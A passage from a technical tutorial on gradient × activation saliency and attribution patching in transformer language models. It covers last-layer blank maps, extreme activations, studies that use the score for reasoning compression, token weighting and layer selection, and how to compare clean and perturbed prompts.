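where $y_c^l$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. This looks like gradient × activation, but the gradient comes from the added classifier and not from BERT's own output. The scores therefore show where a layer holds information that a classifier can use, and BERT itself may never use it. The gradient is also the same for every token, since the classifier sees only their average, so all the differences between tokens come from their states.

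The results illustrate why a score belongs to a position rather than to the word there. For estimating the number of words in a sentence, the highest-scoring tokens at the higher layers were full stops and the separator marker. A full stop itself reveals little about length, but its state had kept some information about its position, while other frequent tokens had lost theirs. Accuracy on this task fell from 0.91 at the first layer to 0.44 at the last. When Mohebbi and colleagues swapped two neighbouring words, such as "at" and "the", the scores of the swapped tokens rose sharply. When they reversed two clauses joined by "and" or "but", the state of the joining word changed far more than the others. Neither joining word is odd in itself, so the state at its position must hold information about the order of the clauses.

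They repeated the scoring with classifiers trained on a tenth of the data, and the average correlation with the original scores was between 0.60 and 0.84, depending on the task. They take this to rule out a major role for the classifier. The result suggests that the patterns are stable, but two classifiers could both use information that BERT ignores.

The other response is to convert the position scores back into word scores. Hou and Castanon (2023) did this in *Decoding Layer Saliency in Language Transformers*, using RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. They start from gradient × activation at a chosen layer. To find out which words a position represents, they use RoBERTa's language-model head, the component that learned in training to predict the token at each position from its final state. They apply this head to the inner layer's states, keep only the probabilities for tokens that occur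 in the input, and divide up each position's score accordingly:

$$\text{score}(t) = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_j \hat{P}_j^l(t)\, A_j^l\Big)$$

where $\hat{P}_j^l(t)$ is the head's probability for token $t$ at position $j$. For example, suppose a position has a score of 1.0, and the head gives 0.6 to "larger", 0.2 to "Atlantic" and the rest to words outside the prompt. Then "larger" receives 0.6, "Atlantic" receives 0.2, and the remaining 0.2 disappears.

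They tested the resulting rankings by tracking the classifier's accuracy as they revealed tokens, highest-scoring first, and as they hid tokens in the same order. The paper describes hiding the lowest-scoring tokens first, but its results make sense only if the highest-scoring tokens were hidden first. The table gives the area under the accuracy curve, which should be high for revealing and low for hiding.

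| Scores | Film reviews: revealing | Film reviews: hiding | News topics: revealing | News topics: hiding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.748 | 0.770 | 0.829 | 0.841 |
| Embeddings | 0.797 | 0.713 | 0.853 | 0.804 |
| Best inner layer, projected to words | 0.867 | 0.609 | 0.895 | 0.739 |

The best inner layers were the seventh of 12 for film reviews and the sixth for news. The gains over the embeddings are substantial, but somewhat inflated because Hou and Castanon chose the best layers from these same results. The last two rows differ in both the layer and the projection, so we can't tell which helped. On news topics, a method based on Shapley values, which needs many runs of the model, did better still, with 0.905 and 0.567.

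The projection relies on the conjecture that the head's probabilities reflect how much each word contributed to a state, but they might instead reflect which word would fit there. The method also gives one score to each distinct token, so it couldn't distinguish the "Atlantic" in the ocean question from the "Atlantic" in the teacher's remark. It doesn't transfer directly to the models that answer prompts, because their heads predict the next token. Such a head would give "Ocean" most of the probability when applied to the state at "Pacific".

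In *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022) measure how much each position contributes to every other in each layer, without using the head. They account for the residual connection and normalisation as well as attention, then combine the layers to trace a prediction back to input words. They report that their explanations are more faithful than those from gradient-based methods.

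The chain rule also gives an exact link between words and inner positions, though for a slightly different quantity. The ordinary gradient × input score of word $i$ splits up over the positions at any layer:

$$x_i \cdot \frac{\partial s}{\partial x_i} = \sum_j \left( \frac{\partial h_j^l}{\partial x_i}\, x_i \right) \cdot g_j^l$$

Each term is the part of the word's score that passes through position $j$ at layer $l$. The terms could show, for instance, that the effect of "teacher" passes mostly through the full stop after the remark. Computing them takes an extra pass for every word, and any faults in the score at the embeddings carry over to them.

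### Why the last layer is blank

At the last layer, the scores are zero for every token in every prompt because of the architecture of current language models.

The model predicts the next token from the final position alone. After the last layer, no attention block remains to move information between positions, so changing the state at any other position can't affect the target score. The gradients at those positions are zero, and so are the saliency scores.

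Second, the model normalises the final position's state before computing the logits, which means that it divides the state by a measure of its length. Multiplying the state by any positive number $c$ therefore leaves the target score unchanged:

$$s(c\,h) = s(h)$$

The right-hand side doesn't depend on $c$, so the derivative of the left-hand side with respect to $c$ is zero. At $c = 1$ that derivative is $g \cdot h$, the gradient × activation score.

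A small example confirms this. Let the output be $y = w \cdot h / \lVert h \rVert$, with $h = (3, 4)$ and $w = (1, 0)$, so that $\lVert h \rVert = 5$ and $y = 0.6$. The gradient is

$$g = \frac{w}{\lVert h \rVert} - \frac{(w \cdot h)\, h}{\lVert h \rVert^3} = (0.2,\ 0) - (0.072,\ 0.096) = (0.128,\ -0.096)$$

and the score is $0.128 \times 3 - 0.096 \times 4 = 0$.

Only the final position matters at this layer. As its state shrinks, the output stays at 0.6 until the state is almost zero, then falls. It reaches 0 when the state is exactly zero, because software adds a tiny constant to the divisor. Deleting the state therefore lowers the output by 0.6, and the first-order estimate captures none of that drop.

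A blank last-layer map, like the nearly blank one for Llama-3.1-70B in the diabetes study by Liu and colleagues, is therefore not evidence about the model or the prompt. The tiny constant and rounding errors leave small non-zero scores, and scaling each layer's colours separately would turn these into a bright but meaningless pattern. The gradient norm, by contrast, is 0.16 in the example, so a map of gradient norms at the last layer shows a single bright cell at the final position.

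Some software returns the last hidden state after the final normalisation instead of before it. The logits are a linear function of this normalised state, so if the target is a logit or a difference between two logits, and the unembedding adds no constant, the score at the final position equals the entire target score. In the example, the normalised state is $(0.6, 0.8)$, the gradient is $(1, 0)$ and the score is 0.6. The other positions still get zero. Two researchers running the same model on the same prompt could therefore get different last rows, one blank and the other with a single bright cell. Recording the output of the last block directly, before the normalisation, avoids this discrepancy.

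### What the scores at one layer add up to

In the linear toy model, the scores at each layer added up to the target score, but in a real model their total measures something else. Suppose we multiply every state at layer $l$ by the same number $c$ and let the later layers run. The rate at which the target score changes, starting from $c = 1$, is

$$\frac{d}{dc}\, s(c\,h_1^l, \dots, c\,h_T^l)\Big|_{c=1} = \sum_i g_i^l \cdot h_i^l = \sum_i A_i^l$$

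So if the scores at a layer add up to 5, making every state there 1% longer raises the target by about 0.05.

In most current language models, this total has a rather surprising meaning. These are pre-norm models, in which each attention or feed-forward block normalises the states that it reads, and then adds its result to the unnormalised residual stream. (The equations for the residual stream given earlier left this step out.) Suppose we double all the states at layer $l$:

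1. The next block normalises the doubled states, gets the same vectors as before and adds the same result.
2. The stream now consists of the old states at double length plus an addition of the usual length. Apart from its overall length, this is the stream that we would have got by keeping the old states and halving the addition.
3. The following blocks and the final normalisation ignore overall length, so the same reasoning applies at every later step.

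Doubling the stream at one layer thus has exactly the same effect on the output as halving everything that the later blocks add. Let $a$ be a number that multiplies all those later additions. Then

$$\sum_i A_i^l = -\frac{ds}{da}\Big|_{a=1}$$

The scores at a layer add up to minus the effect of scaling up the later blocks' additions. The last layer has no later blocks, so its scores add up to zero.

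We can check the sign with the small example. If a single position holds $h = (0, 4)$ and the last block adds $(3, 0)$, the final state is still $(3, 4)$ and the output is still 0.6. Scaling $h$ doesn't change what the block adds, so the score is the earlier gradient times $h$, or $-0.096 \times 4 = -0.384$. Scaling up the block's addition instead changes the output at a rate of $0.128 \times 3 = 0.384$, the same number with the opposite sign.

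The score is negative because the block supplied all the evidence for the answer and $h$ only diluted it by adding length. A negative total at an early layer may therefore just mean that later layers strengthen the answer. Totals at different layers aren't shares of one quantity, because each compares the stream with a different set of later blocks. If the scores add up to −3 at layer 5 and 2 at layer 25, this doesn't show that the prompt first counted against the answer and then in favour of it.

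The same argument applies to a single position. Doubling one state has the same effect as halving whatever the later blocks add at that position, so the state's score is minus the effect of scaling up those additions. At the second-to-last layer, the state at "teacher" can still affect the answer, because the last attention block may copy information from it to the final position. But its score is exactly zero, because nothing the last layer adds at "teacher" itself can affect the answer. The same is true of every other position except the final one, so in a pre-norm model the blank part of the map covers the last row and nearly all of the row before it.

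At earlier layers the scores generally aren't zero, but they can still miss a position that matters. If the model reads a position only at the next layer, the position's score is zero even if the answer depends entirely on what the model read there. A low score at an inner layer is therefore weak evidence that a position doesn't matter. This is because the baseline is zero, and moving a state towards zero changes only its length. If the baseline is a state from another prompt, as in attribution patching, the direction usually changes too, and this particular cancellation no longer occurs.

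BERT and RoBERTa normalise the residual stream after each addition, so none of this applies directly to them, and the scores that Hou and Castanon started from don't have this problem.

### Positions with very large activations

In many language models, a few entries in the states at certain positions are hundreds or thousands of times larger than typical entries. This often happens at the first token, which also tends to attract heavy attention, and sometimes at a punctuation mark. The score multiplies the state by the gradient, and in a pre-norm model these large entries can make it either too high or too low.

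A hypothetical state at the first position might have one entry of 1,000, with the remaining entries forming a vector of length 10. If the later blocks add vectors of length 10 there, each addition changes the state's direction by at most about half a degree. Scaling these additions up slightly makes almost no difference, so the score is close to zero. Attention heads may still depend on that position, and deleting its state could badly disrupt the model.

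Now suppose a later block removes the large entry by adding −1,000, and some head reads the position afterwards. Lengthening the original state by only 0.1% raises the entry to 1,001, but the block still subtracts 1,000. This leaves an entry of 1 in a state of length 10, a noticeable change. The score extrapolates from this steep slope to a state of zero, so it can be enormous without being a sensible estimate of anything.

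Large entries also magnify numerical errors. Suppose the entry of 1,000 has a gradient of 0.002, so it adds 2 to the dot product. If the other entries add −2, the true score is zero, but a 5% error in that one gradient would produce a score of 0.1. Models usually run in 16-bit arithmetic, so a suspicious score is worth recomputing at higher precision.

A reasonable precaution is to exclude the first position when setting a map's colour scale and to report its score separately. In chat models this position usually holds a formatting marker, so excluding it doesn't omit any of the prompt's words.

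Positions with extreme activations can also mislead when we compare two prompts. The first token has the same activations in both ocean prompts, so its two scores can differ only because the gradients differ. If the activations are large enough, a trivial change in the gradient could produce the biggest difference on the map.

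## What has the score been used for on unaltered text?

Researchers have used gradient × activation on single texts to decide which words of a model's reasoning to keep, which words to emphasise in training, and which layers or blocks to study. The evidence for the score in this work is mostly indirect, in that methods or models built with it perform better. Such an improvement shows that the scores carry useful information, but not that a token's score estimates the effect of deleting its state. The improvement is stronger evidence when random or simpler scores do worse in the same procedure.

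### Shortening written reasoning

Many language models write out a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer. Long chains take time and computation, so Zhao and colleagues use saliency to decide which tokens a model could do without. Their method, MIST, gives each reasoning token two scores. Necessity is the drop in the log-probability of the correct answer when they set the token's state to zero, which they estimate with gradient × activation. For sufficiency, they run the model on the question without any reasoning, replace the state at the final position with the token's state from the full run, and measure how much likelier the correct answer becomes:

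$$\psi_i = \log p(a \mid x, \text{patch}(i)) - \log p(a \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the question and $a$ the answer. The first-order estimate at layer $l$ has the form of attribution patching:

$$\hat\psi_i^l = \tilde g^l \cdot (h_i^l - \tilde h^l)$$

where $\tilde h^l$ and $\tilde g^l$ are the state and gradient at the final position of the run without reasoning. MIST therefore needs two backward passes for each chain, one through the full run for necessity and one through the run without reasoning for sufficiency.

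In the sufficiency estimate, the term $\tilde g^l \cdot \tilde h^l$ is the same for every token, so the ranking at a given layer depends only on how far each token's state points in the direction that makes the answer likelier. In late layers, a state mostly encodes the model's prediction of the next token, so a token just before the answer could score highly for that reason alone. This would fit Zhao and colleagues' worked example, a word problem with the answer \$120, in which necessity highlighted the numbers but sufficiency highlighted tokens related to buying, spending, currency and equality.

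The necessity and sufficiency scores also select very different tokens. On 100 solutions to competition problems, their rankings had a correlation of −0.07, and the top 30% of tokens under each ranking overlapped by 28%, about what would be expected by chance. Zhao and colleagues see the two scores as complementary and combine them, with a weight of 0.6 on necessity. The low overlap also suggests that "the important tokens" may not be a single well-defined set.

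To test the method, they cut each model's own correct solutions to between 50% and 90% of their tokens before retraining the model on them. The table compares MIST with its strongest rival, TokenSkip, which uses a separately trained model to judge which tokens matter. All changes are relative to fine-tuning on full solutions. (The paper's text treats the accuracy changes as percentage points, though its table captions call them relative.)

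| Benchmark and model | MIST: accuracy | MIST: tokens saved | TokenSkip: accuracy | TokenSkip: tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school arithmetic, Qwen2.5-7B | −2.4 | 21.3% | −4.3 | 20.0% |
| Grade-school arithmetic, Mistral-7B | −1.3 | 13.4% | −2.1 | 10.4% |
| Competition maths, Qwen2.5-1.5B | +5.3 | 9.3% | −4.1 | 10.2% |
| Competition maths, Llama-3.1-8B | +1.2 | 10.6% | −2.3 | 13.8% |
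| Mixed reasoning, Llama-3.1-8B | +3.7 | 11.6% | +1.5 | 4.6% |
| Academic questions, Qwen2.5-1.5B | −2.8 | 20.8% | −4.3 | −0.5% |
| Academic questions, Llama-3.1-8B | −1.0 | 3.4% | −2.5 | 1.2% |

MIST had the better accuracy in every row, and the gradient-norm method did worse than both. Zhao and colleagues also report that MIST consistently outperformed their baselines, which included random selection. This makes the result fairly good indirect evidence.

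However, a simpler rule that always kept numbers and symbols might achieve much of MIST's gain, and the baselines don't include one. On grade-school arithmetic, with half the tokens kept, MIST retained 75% of the numbers and 66% of the mathematical operators, while a method based on attention weights retained only 22% of the numbers.

The closest thing to a test of gradient × activation alone is a version of MIST that uses only necessity. On competition maths with Llama-3.1-8B, it scored at most 3.4 points below the full method, while a version using only sufficiency scored up to 7.5 points below. Necessity therefore seems more useful than sufficiency.

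Another version, which uses only the second-to-last layer, lost up to 4.6 points. Zhao and colleagues take this as support for combining layers, but the comparison is unfair. In pre-norm models such as these, gradient × activation at that layer is zero for every position except those that directly produce the answer, so this version had almost no necessity signal.

Zhao and colleagues also tested the estimate directly on Qwen2.5-1.5B. The top 30% of tokens by estimated necessity agreed with the top 30% by the actual effect of deletion at a rate of 0.72, compared with 0.30 expected by chance. This is better evidence about the score than any of the accuracy figures, although it comes from one small model on arithmetic problems.

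### Weighting tokens in training

Pala and colleagues use saliency to decide how strongly each token should count in reinforcement learning. They build on GRPO, a common method for training models on problems with checkable answers. The model writes several solutions to each problem (eight in their experiments), and each correct solution earns a reward. A solution's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. Training makes solutions with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. Every token in a solution gets the same advantage, so a filler word counts as much as a word in the decisive step.

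GRAIL multiplies the advantage by a weight for each token, based on the elementwise norm of gradient × activation, with the solution's final answer as the target. Five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters were trained with it and tested on six mathematics benchmarks. Their average accuracy was 2.6 to 4.3 percentage points higher than with GRPO, with a mean gain of 3.6 points across the five models.

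These figures probably overstate the method's benefit somewhat. For the two Qwen3 models, they come from a variant that applies the weights only to incorrect solutions. Applying them to all solutions reduces the gain from 3.7 points to about 3 for the 4B model, and from 4.3 to 1.1 for the 8B model. The average also gives each benchmark equal weight, and the two smallest, with 30 and 40 problems, account for about 60% of the headline gain on Qwen3-8B. Pala and colleagues report a very small p-value, but their test treats 30 combinations of model and benchmark as independent observations when they come from only five pairs of trained models.

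There is no comparison with random weights, so some of the gain could come from weighting tokens unevenly at all, or from the fixed rule that gives the final answer's tokens the maximum weight. The nearest substitute is an experiment in which they computed the weights at different depths of Qwen3-4B:

| Where the score comes from | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Input embeddings | 58.15% |
| First hidden layer | 56.01% |
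| Middle layer | 55.05% |
| Second-to-last layer | 53.41% |
| No weights (GRPO) | 55.20% |

Weights from the middle layer gave no improvement and those from the second-to-last layer made the model worse, so uneven weights alone evidently aren't enough. Pala and colleagues attribute the decline to the gradient having to pass through all the attention layers. The mixing of information between positions may also contribute, because training adjusts the probability of the word at each position, while a score at an inner layer partly reflects other words. These results are good evidence that the choice of layer matters for the norm, but they don't apply to the signed dot product.

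GRAIL outperformed OAR-G, which derives token weights from gradients after adding noise to the embeddings. The lead was 1.5 points on Qwen3-4B and 6.3 on Qwen3-8B. OAR-G did worse than plain GRPO on Qwen3-8B, which makes the larger lead less impressive.

The weights partly reflect position, since they were highest in the first and last tenths of a solution whether or not the answer was correct. In between, incorrect solutions had higher weights than correct ones. Pala and colleagues suggest that the weights cluster around mistakes, which would explain why weighting only incorrect solutions worked best. They offer this as a hypothesis and don't compare the weights with the locations of known errors.

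### Choosing layers and blocks

The score can also rank the layers at one token position instead of the tokens at one layer. *ScopeSAE* (Zeng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses this ranking to choose the hidden states for training a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. Ideally, each vector, or feature, stands for something recognisable, such as words of comparison. Researchers usually train an autoencoder on states from one fixed layer. *ScopeSAE* instead computes gradient × activation for each token at layers 3 to 11 of Llama-3.2-1B, with the log-probability of the next token as the target, and trains on each token's highest-scoring state.

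This autoencoder produced 5,319 interpretable features, compared with 2,916 for a similar one trained on layer 11. Putting the layer 11 autoencoder's rewritten states back into the model raised the cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability of the actual next token, by 0.10. Doing the same with this autoencoder's states lowered it by 0.20, so the model predicted the text better from those states than from its own.

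Using the next token to choose the layer could leak the answer. However, the cross-entropy still fell by 0.21 when the layer was chosen using the model's own predicted token instead. When the actual next token was used, the whole improvement came from tokens that the model already predicted correctly, and the cross-entropy rose by 0.14 on the others. The procedure seems to make the model more confident in its existing predictions.

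The most informative experiment on the score compares it with other ways of choosing the layer. One sets each layer's whole state to zero and measures the drop in log-probability, which gradient × activation approximates. Another removes only what each layer adds to the residual stream. An earlier method, RouteSAE, learns the choice together with the autoencoder.

| How the layer is chosen | Share of tokens assigned to layer 3 | Interpretable features | Change in cross-entropy |
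|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × activation | 15% | 5,319 | −0.20 |
| Removing what each layer adds | 18% | 5,040 | −0.12 |
| Setting the whole state to zero | 100% | 3,353 | +0.11 |
| Learned choice (RouteSAE) | 99% | 2,784 | +0.11 |

Selecting layers by the score and by actual deletion gave different layers for about 85% of tokens. Zeng and colleagues count this in the score's favour, arguing that deleting an early state disrupts everything computed from it, while the score isolates the layer's own contribution. But if the score works better because it differs from the effect of deletion, its success can't show that it estimates that effect well.

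In a pre-norm model such as this one, a state's score is minus the effect of scaling up whatever the later blocks add at that position, so "the layer's own contribution" isn't quite right either. The score is highest at the layer where scaling up those later additions helps the target least. The model may have computed its prediction at a different layer.

Using a variety of layers may also explain much of the gain. In the table, the two rules that spread their choices over many layers did well, and the two that nearly always chose layer 3 did badly. Picking one of the nine layers at random would test this, but Zeng and colleagues don't report such a control.

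In *A Single Direction of Truth*, O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025) apply attribution to individual attention heads and feed-forward blocks instead of whole layers, with a classifier's score as the target. They gave Gemma-2 models a passage followed by a sentence that the passage either supported or didn't. The classifier, a linear probe, was trained to recognise unsupported sentences, or contextual hallucinations, from the hidden state at the final full stop. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.97 and 0.99 on two sets of news summaries, and 0.75 on invented stories that end by contradicting an earlier fact.

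O'Neill and colleagues traced where the probe's signal comes from by multiplying each component's output $u$ by the gradient $g$ of the probe's score with respect to the residual stream that receives it. The product $g \cdot u$ estimates how much adding that output to the stream raises the score. Scaling a single output usually changes the stream's direction as well as its length, so this version avoids the cancellation that can hide the importance of a whole state. They averaged the products over the tokens of the last sentence, and then over the 100 texts in each dataset with the highest probe scores.

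For a probe at layer 10 of Gemma-2-9B, the feed-forward blocks in layers 7 and 8 raised the score, with layer 8 the strongest, and the block in layer 9 lowered it. The other feed-forward blocks had averages below 0.02 in absolute value. The pattern was the same in all three datasets. The averages for attention heads fluctuated around zero, and different heads ranked highest in different datasets. O'Neill and colleagues conclude that a few feed-forward blocks carry the signal. These blocks, which they call "late-layer", are late only relative to the probe, since the model has 42 layers.

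The consistency across datasets is encouraging, but the study did not test whether disabling the blocks in layers 7 to 9 changes the probe's score as predicted. The averages could also hide attention heads that raise the score in some texts and lower it in others.

Their causal experiment tested the probe's direction, not the attribution to blocks. They added that direction to a hidden state at layer 10 of the smaller Gemma-2-2B while it summarised news articles. At the strongest positive setting, 86% of the summaries contained hallucinations. At the strongest negative setting, 35% did, but 84% of the summaries were repetitive.

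The attribution also covers only texts that the probe confidently labelled as hallucinated, so a block that raises the probe's score on every text would look as important as one that responds to hallucination. The datasets already pair each passage with a supported and an unsupported sentence, and subtracting one sentence's attributions from the other's could separate these two kinds of block.

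## How should a clean and a perturbed prompt be compared?

There are two ways to compare a clean and a perturbed prompt. One is to compute a saliency map for each prompt and subtract the clean map from the perturbed one. The other is attribution patching, which multiplies the difference between the two prompts' hidden states by the gradient from one of the runs. Both produce a score for each token at each layer, but they measure different things, and their scores can even have opposite signs.

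Either way, each token in one prompt needs a counterpart in the other. The teacher's remark has none in the clean ocean prompt, so a better clean prompt for this purpose includes a harmless remark of the same length:

> Is the Pacific Ocean larger than the Atlantic Ocean? My teacher says the Atlantic is colder. Answer yes or no.

The perturbed prompt is the same as before, with "larger" in place of "colder". If each of these words is a single token, all the positions match.

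### What the two procedures estimate

Let $h_i^l$ and $g_i^l$ be the state and gradient at position $i$ and layer $l$ in the clean run, and let $\tilde h_i^l$ and $\tilde g_i^l$ be those in the perturbed run. Map subtraction gives

$$D_i^l = \tilde g_i^l \cdot \tilde h_i^l - g_i^l \cdot h_i^l$$

Each product estimates the drop from zeroing that state, so $D$ estimates how much the drop differs between the prompts. It therefore indicates whether the answer depends more on this position in the perturbed prompt than in the clean one.

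Attribution patching gives

$$P_i^l = g_i^l \cdot (\tilde h_i^l - h_i^l)$$

This estimates how much the clean run's target score would change if we replaced only this state with its counterpart from the perturbed run, and so how much of the edit's effect the state could produce by itself. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) uses this version. It takes two forward passes and one backward pass for the whole table, while map subtraction takes two of each.

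The gradient can also come from the perturbed run. *Conversations* (Niranjan, Yeo and Jaidka, 2025) computes $\tilde g \cdot (h - \tilde h)$, which estimates the effect of putting the clean state back into the perturbed run. The two versions approximate the two directions of activation patching, which *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) calls noising and denoising. Noising puts perturbed states into the clean run to test whether the clean states are necessary for the clean answer. Denoising puts clean states into the perturbed run to test whether they are sufficient to restore that answer.

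Heimersheim and Nanda stress that noising and denoising are not symmetric. Suppose the clean remark is "My cousin says the Atlantic is colder", and a model answers "no" only when it reads both "teacher" and "larger". Noising inserts the embedding of one of these words into the clean run, which changes nothing because the other word is still missing, so it finds neither. Denoising restores one clean word in the perturbed run, and restoring either one brings back "yes", so it finds both. If either word alone were enough to cause the error, noising would find both and denoising neither. The gradient estimates miss the same effects, so it is worth computing both versions, which takes one more backward pass.

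### A worked example

Suppose the output depends on a single activation $a$ through

$$F(a) = \frac{a}{1+a}, \qquad F'(a) = \frac{1}{(1+a)^2}$$

with $a = 1$ on the clean prompt and $a = 3$ on the perturbed one.

| | Clean | Perturbed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 1 | 3 | +2 |
| Output | 0.5 | 0.75 | +0.25 |
| Gradient | 0.25 | 0.0625 | −0.1875 |
| Gradient × activation | 0.25 | 0.1875 | −0.0625 |

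The activation tripled and the output rose, yet the gradient × activation score fell. The activation caused the entire rise, since nothing else changed, but someone who subtracted the maps might conclude that it had become less important or even worked against the rise.

Attribution patching gets the sign right but not the size. It predicts a rise of $2 \times 0.25 = 0.5$ with the clean gradient, twice the true value, and $2 \times 0.0625 = 0.125$ with the perturbed gradient, half the true value. (Niranjan and colleagues' version would give −0.125, because it estimates the change from going back to the clean state.) Both estimates are off because the slope flattens between $a = 1$ and $a = 3$, so neither endpoint's gradient equals the average slope along the path.

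Averaging the slope along the path fixes this. *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders* (2023) derives the rule, which is integrated gradients with one input as the baseline for the other:

$$F(3) - F(1) = (3 - 1) \int_0^1 F'(1 + 2t)\, dt = 0.25$$

The equality is exact, but a computer has to approximate the integral with a few points, each of which requires a forward and backward pass. Here the slopes at $a = 1.5$ and $a = 2.5$ already give 0.24. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) uses this kind of average to score attention heads and feed-forward blocks on pairs of prompts.

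### Why a difference between maps isn't the cause of a difference in output

The relation between the two procedures explains the wrong sign in the example:

$$D = \underbrace{g \cdot (\tilde h - h)}_{\text{change in the state}} + \underbrace{(\tilde g - g) \cdot \tilde h}_{\text{change in the slope}}$$

The first term is attribution patching with the clean gradient. The second reflects how the output's sensitivity to the state has changed. In the example the terms are $0.5$ and $-0.1875 \times 3 = -0.5625$, and subtracting the maps gives only their sum, $-0.0625$.

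At some positions, the two saliency maps can differ only because the gradient changed. The word "teacher" comes before the edited word, so its hidden states don't change and its attribution patching score is exactly zero. Its gradient may still change, because later positions now combine it with a false claim. Subtracting the maps would then show a difference at "teacher", even though swapping its hidden states between the two prompts would have no effect.

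A large difference between maps is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a change in output. The table adds two functions to the example, again with the activation going from 1 to 3.

| Output | True change | Change in gradient × activation | Attribution patching, clean gradient | Attribution patching, perturbed gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a/(1+a)$ | +0.25 | −0.0625 | +0.5 | +0.125 |
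| $\ln a$ | +1.10 | 0 | +2 | +0.67 |
| $(a-2)^2$ | 0 | +8 | −4 | +4 |

The map stays exactly the same for the logarithm even though the output rises, and it changes a great deal for the square even though the output doesn't change. Attribution patching also fails on the square, but its two versions have opposite signs there, which at least indicates a problem.

The problem with map subtraction is that its baseline for each prompt is zero, a state that occurs in neither. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), which introduced integrated gradients, defines an attribution as relative to a baseline input. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) describes attribution as dividing up the difference in output between an input and its baseline. An explanation of the difference between two prompts should therefore use one as the baseline for the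 other.

*Explaining the root causes of unit-level changes* (2022) makes a related distinction between changes in a function's inputs and changes in the function itself. In a language model, the function from one inner state to the answer also depends on the states at other positions. When an edit to the prompt changes those states, it changes this function too, even though the model's weights stay the same. Subtracting one prompt's saliency map from the other's then mixes the two kinds of change.

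Map subtraction is still a reasonable way to test whether the answer depends less on the words of the question once the misleading claim is present. Attribution patching can't test this because the question's states don't change. But map subtraction doesn't justify a conclusion like "the answer changed because saliency moved to the remark".

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) warns that all gradient-based attributions are associational and become causal only under assumptions that researchers rarely state. This seems right for claims about the world outside the model but a bit too strong for hidden states, because we can overwrite a hidden state and rerun the model. Attribution patching estimates the result of doing so, though its accuracy varies by component. Kramár and colleagues mostly studied small components such as neurons, and they caution that the method may work less well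 for whole residual-stream states.

Attribution patching does come with a free check. Replacing every state at a layer turns the rest of the clean run into the perturbed run, so the scores at any layer should add up to roughly the known change in the target score:

$$\sum_i P_i^l \approx \tilde s - s$$

If the target fell by 4 but the scores at layer 12 add up to −11, that row is unreliable. A close match is weaker evidence that a row is reliable, since errors at different positions can cancel.

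### Matching the positions

The safest edits keep the number of tokens the same. Kramár and colleagues compare "City: Barcelona, Country: Spain" with "City: Beijing, Country: China", using place names that are each a single token. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025), which studies prompts made of worked examples, keeps the token count the same within every input and output field. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends replacing key words with similar words of equal token length, partly because the result is still an ordinary prompt.

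This rules out many of the edits that people care about. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, studied six kinds of perturbation, but used activation patching for only two of them, random token substitution and shuffling, because typos and word changes can alter the token count. For their other measurements they cut every text to 128 tokens. As they acknowledge, this makes the tables the same size without making the tokens correspond. A single typo early in the ocean question shows the problem:

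| Position | Clean | Perturbed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Pacific | Pac |
| 4 | Ocean | fic |
| 5 | larger | Ocean |
| 6 | than | larger |

If the perturbation adds or removes a token, every later token lines up with its neighbour, so subtracting position by position gives large differences all the way to the end of the prompt. Chan and colleagues found that typos and random character changes produced the hidden states least similar to the clean ones, and some of that difference is probably due to misalignment.

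Other researchers have handled unequal lengths in these ways:

- *reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying models that score answers, cuts the longer sequence and copies states position by position. This is fine before the first edit that changes the length, but not after it.
- *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) adds padding tokens to a prompt until it is as long as the text it is compared with. The extra positions then have a counterpart, but it is filler.
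- *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) matches the section markers of a fixed template, then interpolates between them. A token a third of the way through one section is matched with the token a third of the way through the same section of the other prompt. This compares the right regions, though not always the right words.

For a typo in ordinary text, matching by word seems better. For map subtraction, we can add the scores of "Pac" and "fic" and compare the sum with the score of "Pacific". Attribution patching needs one vector from each prompt. The best candidate is the state at "fic", the only fragment whose state can depend on the whole misspelt word, but this leaves "Pac" without a counterpart. After the misspelt word, we can match tokens by shifting them one place, though their states may differ slightly just because their positions have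 changed.

A sentence added to the perturbed prompt has no counterpart in the clean one. Using zero as the missing clean state would just give gradient × activation again, so adding a neutral sentence to the clean prompt is more informative, as with "colder".

The neutral sentence also determines what the comparison can detect. Heimersheim and Nanda use the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between them finds the parts of the model that distinguish the two people, but not the parts that recognise a political leader, because those do the same thing in both runs. In the same way, comparing "colder" with "larger" tests the content of the claim, and comparing "cousin" with "teacher" tests the authority behind it. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise using several perturbed prompts.

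Loose pairs have the opposite problem. They differ in too many ways. To find layers involved in empathy, Niranjan and colleagues compare "The floods destroyed entire villages. That's" with "A child was killed in the protests. That's". The topic and nearly every word change, so a high score could reflect any of these differences. The tokens before "That's" don't correspond in meaning either.

### Keeping the same target score

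Both prompts should be scored with the same target, such as $z_{\text{yes}} - z_{\text{no}}$, even when the perturbation flips the answer from yes to no. Explaining the answer the model gave in each case would change the target to $z_{\text{no}} - z_{\text{yes}}$ for the perturbed prompt. If "larger" in the question contributes 1.2 towards "yes" in both prompts, its scores would then be 1.2 and −1.2, and subtracting them would show a change of −2.4 even though its contribution was the same.

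The target should therefore stay fixed. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which studies how models count letters, keeps the clean prompt's correct answer as the target when scoring the perturbed prompt. Kramár and colleagues also take the target from the clean prompt. If the target is a logit difference, the wrong answer has to stay fixed too.

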